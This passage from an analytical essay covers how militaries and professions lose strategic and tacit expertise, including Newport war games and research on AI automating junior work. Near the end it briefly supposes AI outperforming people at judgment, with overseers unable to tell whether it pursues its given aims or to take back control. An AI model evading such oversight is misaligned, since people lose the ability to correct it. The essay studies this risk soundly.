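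The Defense Science Board judged existing nuclear weapons expertise to be generally of high quality, and its warnings were mainly about what would happen as older people retired. Many of the people it heard from, like the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, had a career interest in calling their expertise fragile.

### A general decline in American strategy

Krepinevich and Watts claim more broadly that American leaders have become worse at strategy since at least the early 1970s. Apart from Vietnam and Iraq, their main evidence is the national security strategies that the White House published in 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2006. They found these to be little more than lists of desirable goals. In the 2002 edition, for example, the White House promised to work with others to defuse regional conflicts but did not explain how. Krepinevich and Watts acknowledge that the missing details may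 have been in classified papers.

A claim of decline also needs an earlier period when strategy was better. According to Charles P. Moore, people who argue that American strategy has declined usually place its peak between victory in the Second World War and Project Solarium in 1953. In that exercise, President Eisenhower had three teams argue for competing policies toward the Soviet Union.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who worked on strategic planning in the White House, doubted that such a peak ever existed. He told Krepinevich and Watts that neither the United States nor any other modern great power had ever done strategy well by academic standards. If he is right, historians may be comparing an ordinary present with a few celebrated episodes. Krepinevich and Watts also list successes during the supposed decline, such as the decision to offset the Soviet bloc's greater number of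 tanks with better technology.

Even if strategy did get worse, a lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the United States fought repeatedly in those decades. Krepinevich and Watts instead blame leaders who confuse strategy with listing goals. They also think people either have the mental skills for strategy by their early twenties or never will, regardless of experience. If so, a country would need to find talented people and put them in the right jobs, and years without war would do little harm to their talent.

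Their evidence for this is thin. They cite brain research on how people solve problems by sudden insight, and one author's impression that most students at the National War College lacked the talent. Neither source tracks people's careers to test whether practice makes them better strategists.

### Civilians who planned for nuclear war

The civilians who shaped American nuclear strategy in the 1950s included Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied mathematical logic, and Thomas Schelling, an economist. None of them had commanded bombers, so they should have done badly if strategists had to learn from execution.

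At RAND, Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied where the Air Force should base its bombers. They concluded that a surprise Soviet attack on overseas bases could destroy many bombers before they took off. The Air Force then planned to use those bases mainly for refueling. The study also helped establish a basic idea of deterrence, that a country needs weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. Officers who had bombed Germany and Japan had not made the bombers' vulnerability to surprise attack central to their plans, perhaps because in that war a bomber force could take losses and fly again the next week.

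The civilians used Air Force data as well as theory, and talked to officers who knew how bombers operated, so they might be an example of people learning alongside those with practical experience. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the officers' experience gave them less of an advantage than usual. In Vietnam, civilian planners wrongly expected gradually heavier bombing to make the North give in, but Army officers with far more combat experience also misjudged that war.

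It is also uncertain how good the civilians' nuclear strategy was. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States, but it might not have attacked even if the strategy had been worse. In the late 1970s, the historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Krepinevich and Watts cite interviews from the early 1990s in which former members of the Soviet General Staff contradicted him. One recalled that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been visibly terrified during a nuclear exercise in 1972.

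Krepinevich and Watts conclude that George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two diplomats who had served in Moscow, understood Soviet priorities better than Pipes. Kennan and Bohlen had no experience of executing a nuclear strategy either, but they had dealt with the Soviets in person. Pipes was an expert on Russian history, so knowing the country evidently did not guarantee a correct judgment.

### War games at Newport

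The US Navy between the world wars is the best counterexample to the argument. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought imaginary battles with model ships on the floor, often with Japan as the enemy. No officer anywhere had fought a war between carrier fleets. Chester Nimitz, who studied at Newport in the early 1920s, commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war against Japan. He later said that the games had covered the war so thoroughly that only the Japanese suicide aircraft surprised him.

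The games helped change the Navy's strategy. An early plan was to sail quickly across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. When officers played this out repeatedly, the fleet tended to arrive damaged and far from any base that could repair it. The officers came to favor a slower advance that captured islands along the way, which is roughly what the Navy did in the war.

Nimitz gave the Naval War College too much credit. The attack on Pearl Harbor was a surprise, and in August 1942 the Japanese sank four Allied cruisers in a night battle at Savo Island, for which the American crews were badly prepared. Players can learn only what a game's designers put into the rules, and the college's designers underestimated Japanese torpedoes. Officers could also learn from the Navy's large exercises at sea. Once the war began, the United States built far more ships than Japan could, which would have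 made up for some bad strategy.

Still, the U.S. Navy produced capable commanders after two decades without a major fleet battle. The Victorian Royal Navy had also practiced constantly, but mostly in drills where captains did well by carrying out signals neatly. In the war games at Newport, officers faced an opponent who was trying to win and could exploit the weaknesses in a tidy plan. Strategists may therefore stay competent through a long peace if they regularly face an opponent who is free to surprise them. Senior American leaders missed this kind of practice when they stayed away from nuclear war games in the 2000s.

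### Leaders who rely on experienced advisers

A country might also manage with inexperienced leaders if their advisers have run operations themselves. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders examined this possibility in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) by comparing George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, who both went to war with Iraq. Several people, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, held senior posts under both presidents, but the father knew far more about foreign policy than the son.

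Saunders argues that an experienced president can monitor advisers better because they know he will spot weak plans. An inexperienced president may not know which questions to ask, so his advisers can take more risks. Her work mostly counts against the hope that good staff can make up for a leader's inexperience. But she compares only two wars, and their aims differed. The elder Bush wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which was much easier than replacing its government, as the younger Bush set out to do.

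The Allied leaders of the Second World War are a more encouraging example. Krepinevich and Watts describe how President Roosevelt, Prime Minister Churchill, and the generals George Marshall and Alan Brooke worked out British and American strategy by arguing with one another. Roosevelt admitted that he knew the least about grand strategy, yet he may have influenced the war more than any of the others. None of the four could simply overrule the other three, so each had to defend his ideas.

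Experience both helped and hindered Churchill and Brooke. They had fought in the First World War, and its losses made them wary of invading France. Krepinevich and Watts think the two were right to oppose an invasion in 1942 and even in 1943, when the Allies had too few landing craft, but that Roosevelt and Marshall were right to insist on one in 1944. If Churchill and Brooke had decided alone, they might have waited too long.

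Germany fought skillfully in the Second World War but made poor strategic decisions. Krepinevich and Watts cite an analysis of about sixty battles against the British and Americans, which found that German ground troops inflicted casualties at a rate about 50 percent higher than they suffered. Yet Hitler attacked the Soviet Union without appreciating what it would take to defeat it, and he wasted troops by refusing to let them retreat. His generals' experience was of limited use because he could overrule them.

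### Where strategy differs from production

A factory can test its product before anyone depends on it. The Defense Science Board noted that when the United States still tested nuclear weapons, a failed design was obvious. Factories also inspect parts in large numbers, so they can distinguish a bad process from one bad part. A government cannot evaluate its strategy by fighting the same war repeatedly and comparing the results.

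A few wars are weak evidence of strategic skill. Suppose a good strategist succeeds in 60 percent of campaigns and a poor one in 40 percent. If each fights three campaigns, the poor strategist has about a 46 percent chance of winning at least as many as the good one. Most commanders fight fewer than three comparable campaigns, and no two campaigns are as alike as this example assumes.

It is often unclear why a strategy worked, even when the result is plain. Violence in Iraq fell after Petraeus changed the strategy in 2007. But as Krepinevich and Watts explain, five more American brigades arrived that year, many Sunnis had already begun to turn against al Qaeda, and a major Shia militia stood down. We can't rerun 2007 without the new strategy to see how much it contributed. Judgments of a strategy can also change with time. In 2009 Krepinevich and Watts thought the new strategy looked like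 a winning one, but in 2014 Iraqi forces in Mosul collapsed and the Islamic State captured the city. Historians can argue that the strategy failed, or that later governments wasted its success.

Another difference is that opponents adapt. Krepinevich and Watts contrast strategists with engineers, whose problems can have real solutions because physical laws do not change. Fogbank that was good in the 1980s would still be good today if made the same way. But an admiral in 1916 who fought exactly like Nelson would have sailed close to an enemy with torpedoes and long-range guns. Some of the competence that a navy loses in a century of peace would be obsolete anyway, and an officer who had preserved it perfectly might endanger his own fleet.

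It is hard to tell how much strategic competence an organization has lost. A factory can compare its new product with an old one, as engineers did when they remade Fogbank, but a general staff has no such standard because its predecessors faced different enemies with different weapons. Copying past campaigns may even be harmful, since an opponent can study them too.

A bad batch also tends to be discovered sooner than a bad strategy. The weapons complex discovered the problem with Fogbank about a year after the new facility opened. Britain's navy avoided the consequences of poor doctrine for decades because no rival could challenge it. A rich country can also win with a wasteful strategy and conclude that the strategy was good. The difference is one of degree, since product faults can also go unnoticed. Many British shells at Jutland were defective, and the navy discovered how serious the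 problem was only in battle.

These differences make a real loss of strategic competence easy to miss and a false alarm hard to disprove. A military service that wants a larger budget can claim that its expertise is disappearing, and nobody can check the claim by inspecting a sample.

The predictions on which a strategy depends are easier to check. Krepinevich and Watts report that before the invasion of Iraq, the White House budget director suggested the war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2008 their research center expected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and related operations to cost between $1.3 trillion and $1.7 trillion through 2018. The two figures cover different things, but that doesn't come close to explaining the gap. An organization that recorded such forecasts, and how it expected the enemy to respond, could find out within a year or two whether its judgment was poor,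 even if historians never agreed on whether the war was worth fighting.

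## Models and early data on AI taking over the work people learn from

Officers lose practice in a long peace because there is no war to fight, but AI could take practice away even when an organization is busy. A junior staff officer learns by drafting plans, checking supply figures and having a senior officer criticize the work. If AI drafts the plan in minutes, the senior officer gets a usable draft sooner, but the junior officer misses the chance to make mistakes and have them corrected, and may lack the judgment the army needs twenty years later.

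The evidence on this comes from other kinds of work, mainly surgery, professional services and office jobs.

### Trainee surgeons and the robot

Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic surgery with traditional open surgery at five sites, and ran a separate interview study at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that trainees in open surgery learned well by taking on more of each operation as they improved, but trainees in robotic surgery had a much smaller role. A UC Santa Barbara article quotes him as saying that the robotic surgery trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

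The practice trainees did get was also worse. In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane describes senior surgeons who gave constant, public feedback and kept taking over the controls. Trainees who lost the controls could only sit and think about the mistake, whereas in open surgery they would still have had something to do.

A few trainees learned anyway by bending the rules. They specialized in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed outside the operating room, and struggled through procedures with little supervision. The others finished their training without learning to operate the robot well, but they were still legally entitled to use it on patients, so a hospital's count of qualified surgeons would not have revealed the problem.

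The robot interrupted training just by making the trainee's help optional, even though it was not AI and did not replace the surgeon. Beane (2018) warned that other technologies could have the same effect, leaving a few specialists, a majority who are losing the skill, and organizations that don't know how their people learn. Hospitals could fix much of this by requiring senior surgeons to hand over the controls for a set number of operations, but they would first have to realize that trainees had been learning by helping.

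### Ide's model of novices and experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, by the economist Enrique Ide (2025), models what might happen if this spread through a whole economy. In the model, everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up their tacit knowledge by working beside them. In a 2026 revision, each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

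Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert's project needs two novices. Novices want to learn from the best, so the top 50 experts hire all of them and the other 50 produce nothing. In the next generation, all 100 experts have skills that only the top 50 had before. Average skill rises because the top 50 experts pass on their methods and nobody learns the others'.

If machines take over a quarter of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only 1.5 novices, so the top 67 experts are needed to employ all 100. The top 50 now teach only 75 novices, and the other 25 learn from less skilled experts who would otherwise have taught nobody. Output rises immediately, because the machines outperform novices and more experts are at work. But the next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and it passes on less to its own novices. The shortfall grows with each generation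 until it outweighs the original gain.

In Ide's model, output eventually grows by a factor of n^θ each generation, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ (theta) measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. With θ at 0.5, a value Ide uses, cutting n from 2 to 1.5 reduces growth from 41 percent per generation to 22 percent.

No novice in this example loses a job. The whole loss comes from a change in who teaches them.

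In Ide's model, top experts choose machines over novices even when this harms the economy, because novices can't pay what the training is worth to them. Novices have no savings, and banks won't lend against a skill they can't repossess. Novices can pay only by accepting low wages, and a wage can't fall below zero. If a machine does the job better than a novice who works for nothing, the expert will use the machine, even if the training would have been worth more than the machine's extra output. Ide shows that automation then lowers total welfare if people put enough weight on the future.

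In the 2025 version, Ide made a rough estimate for the United States, assuming that about 65 percent of long-run growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35. With 30 percent automated, output is about 7 percent higher after ten years than without automation, but about 20 percent lower after a century. The estimate shows how large the harm could be if nothing offset it, and Ide does not offer it as a forecast. It leaves out new kinds of junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation.

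### The assumption behind Ide's result

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each expert can run only one project. Suppose a partner at a bank runs one deal with six juniors, and machines take over half of the juniors' work. If the partner still runs one deal, three juniors learn from her instead of six. But if the machines save her enough time to run three deals, she needs nine juniors, so more people learn from her than before.

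Ide analyzes this possibility in the 2026 version and finds that automation can then speed up the spread of skill, but only if the machines save the expert a great deal of time. If they are only slightly better than novices, or if supervising the remaining novices still takes all the expert's time, she can't take on enough extra work to make up for the lost positions. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI points more to lost positions than to experts doing more work.

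The effect also depends on which tasks are automated. Ide points out that automating a task that teaches nothing does not harm learning. A staff officer who no longer has to format slides may have more time to argue about the plan. But such tasks are hard to identify in advance, because people absorb tacit knowledge without noticing.

It is unclear which way this would go for strategists. A general can't run three wars at once, but could perhaps oversee three planning teams. An army has less trouble paying for training than the firms in Ide's model, because it usually promotes its generals from among its own officers and so benefits from what they learn. It can therefore give juniors work that a machine would do better. The surgeons' experience suggests that it might not, because a commander who needs a plan by morning has little reason to wait for a beginner's draft.

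### When apprenticeship still pays

Junior work often pays for the training that comes with it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. The firm earns this money while the associate learns, so it recovers the cost of training even if the associate later leaves for a rival. If AI reviews contracts cheaply, the firm loses the income but still has to train the associate.

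Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when such an arrangement survives. In their model, the trainee can't pay in cash and can't credibly promise to pay later. The expert therefore passes on knowledge gradually, and the trainee stays and does menial work to get the rest. AI makes the menial work less valuable, so the expert can profit from the trainee for less time. It may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees a stronger reason to stay. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*

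The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeship.

For example, if a novice who barely beats the AI produces 100 units of work a day, a graduate must produce at least 272 for training to be safe. If better AI raises the novice's figure to 150, the graduate must produce at least 408. An occupation can therefore become unsafe even if its experts produce as much as before, though it can stay safe if using the better AI raises their output enough.

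Garicano and Rayo are more optimistic than Ide about occupations in which AI makes experts much more productive, because training there remains profitable. But training can be profitable without being good. In Ide's example, every trainee has a position, and the economy still suffers because some of them learn from weaker experts.

### Employment of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that entry-level work is disappearing. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the top two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment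 in the top group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment did not fall. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

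In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If this pattern lasts, employers will pay for more tacit knowledge while giving fewer young people the chance to acquire it.

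Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. To check other explanations, they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth and allowed for other differences between them.

| Differences taken into account | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
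| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last two figures are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. This might mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates. But AI is particularly good at what colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect. The ADP sample also shows a larger gap than national surveys do, and the two groups of occupations had already followed different paths during the pandemic.

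### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have blamed AI too quickly. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home, such as software development and management consulting. Beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms may prefer people who already know the job.

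Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI and to remote work. When they considered the two factors separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

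The timing also supports them, since the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

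However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs, up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler looked at who got new jobs, up to 2025. AI might have become more important in the last year of data, or the ADP firms might be unusual. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market.

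The right response depends heavily on the cause, but either explanation would mean that tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which engineers who sat near their coworkers received 18.3 percent more feedback. A young engineer who works from home may learn less even if the firm hires as many young engineers as before. Lambert and Schindler are more hopeful about this problem, because managers can learn to supervise remote beginners better, and even one day a month in the office seems to help.

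### Why job counts do not measure competence

A fall in hiring does not necessarily reduce a profession's future competence. Many people who take entry-level jobs never become senior, and a profession might train enough successors from a smaller group if it taught them better. In the calculation in the section on experiments, three well-taught trainees were almost as likely to preserve a technique as 20 poorly taught ones.

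Steady hiring doesn't guarantee competence either. The surgical trainees had jobs and earned their qualifications, but most hadn't learned to use the robot well. Ide likewise notes that the employment data show some junior workers lost opportunities, but not where those workers went or who taught them. He thinks a better guide is research on economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people. They started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward.

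The employment figures are also a poor guide to strategists, because they cover occupations such as software development and customer service and include few people who will ever plan a campaign. It is too early to see the effect on senior judgment, since someone who missed out on a first job at 23 in 2024 would not normally hold a senior post until the 2040s.

Employers may replace junior jobs with ones that teach something different. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call centers could start people on supervising and correcting AI, with a path from handling calls to judging call quality and eventually running operations. Beginners would practice on the AI's output instead of on customers' problems. It is unclear whether firms will pay for such careers or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

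Correcting AI could teach a beginner a lot by providing many examples quickly. But a beginner who has never handled a call may not know what a bad answer leads to. The weapons designers had a similar problem with their computer codes, and learned when to distrust them by seeing predictions fail in real tests. A junior planner who corrects an AI's plans would need something comparable, such as a war game in which an opponent exploits the mistakes the planner missed.

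An organization could learn more about its future strategists by testing the competence of its junior staff directly than by counting how many people it hired. It could give them a problem to solve without the AI and compare their answers with those of earlier groups, or put deliberate mistakes in the AI's work and see who finds them.

### Whether human judgment becomes more valuable

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes human judgment more important in war. AI makes predictions easier to produce, but people still have to decide which outcomes they want and what risks are worth taking. More predictions mean more of these decisions. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, armed forces will have a strong reason to keep training good strategists.

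*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that human influence may fade as AI makes human participation unnecessary. Governments and companies have had to listen to people to some extent because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. On this view, an organization that can plan without human strategists will gradually stop listening to them, even if no one decides to remove them.

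The disagreement is partly about whether AI will remain worse than people at judgment. If it does, Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right about the value of judgment, but there may still be too little of it, because the work that teaches a skill can disappear even as the skill becomes more valuable. Employers might respond by competing for the remaining experienced people instead of training new ones, since hiring is quicker and avoids the risk of paying to train someone whom a rival then hires.

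If AI becomes better than people at judgment as well, the loss of human competence may not visibly make plans worse. It would then matter mainly because people could no longer tell whether the AI was pursuing the aims they had given it, or take over if it wasn't. Competition would make it hard to keep people involved as a safeguard, because an army that waits for a human planner to check each decision may lose to one that doesn't.

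A government can still decide to keep people competent for its own reasons, much as it keeps weapons designers in case of a new arms race. This is easier in peacetime planning, where a day's delay does little harm, than in a fast-moving battle. A major drawback is that people would have to make real decisions often enough to stay in practice, including some that the AI would have made better.

### AI as a store of know-how

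AI might also preserve knowledge that retiring experts would otherwise take with them. In the study most often cited for this, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI assistant. Ide reports that the assistant raised agents' rate of resolving problems by 15 percent. Garicano (2025) reports in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that the study covered 5,179 agents and that the least experienced gained most.

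This is what one would expect if the assistant passed on the habits of experienced agents. It is encouraging because many of those habits would be hard to put in a manual. An AI that has learned from thousands of good conversations can suggest a reply to a new customer without anyone writing a rule for it.

Unlike a human teacher, a stored AI model does not retire and can help thousands of beginners at once. Beginners can also ask it follow-up questions at any time, which isn't possible with a drawing or a recorded interview. If Y-12 had trained such a model on the Fogbank crew's work in the 1980s, the later team could at least have asked it what the crew usually did at each step.

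But it could have given them only what was in its data, which would not have included the impurity if nobody had measured it. Customer support is a much easier case than war, because companies record every conversation and soon find out whether the problem was solved. An AI trained on an army's old plans would probably learn what the army's generals approved of, including peacetime habits like those of the Victorian navy. Simulated wars could give it more useful practice, but it would also learn any mistakes in their rules, as the players at Newport did.

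A stored model also goes out of date when opponents change. Experienced people can keep learning from new events, and engineers can retrain a model, but somebody has to notice that the old lessons no longer apply. Ide argues that even if AI makes some tacit knowledge obsolete, people will still need judgment to tell when the AI's output is reliable.

The assistance may also leave fewer people with that judgment. In the 2025 version of his paper, Ide finds that an AI assistant can help experts who missed good training as novices. But novices who expect to have the assistant later have less reason to put effort into learning. Each generation might perform well with the assistant but be less able than the last to notice its mistakes.

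People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves. A diner can tell that a meal is bad without knowing how to cook. But the results of a strategy are rarely as quick and obvious, so a government usually has to judge a plan by its reasoning. That requires people who can think of what the enemy might do and recognize when the plan includes no response to it.

An organization could keep some of this ability by having people write their own plan before they see the AI's, then testing both plans against a human or AI opponent that is free to surprise them. If people's plans kept losing, the organization would have good evidence that the AI was the better planner under those conditions. It would also have people who had practiced planning and seen how the AI's plans fail.
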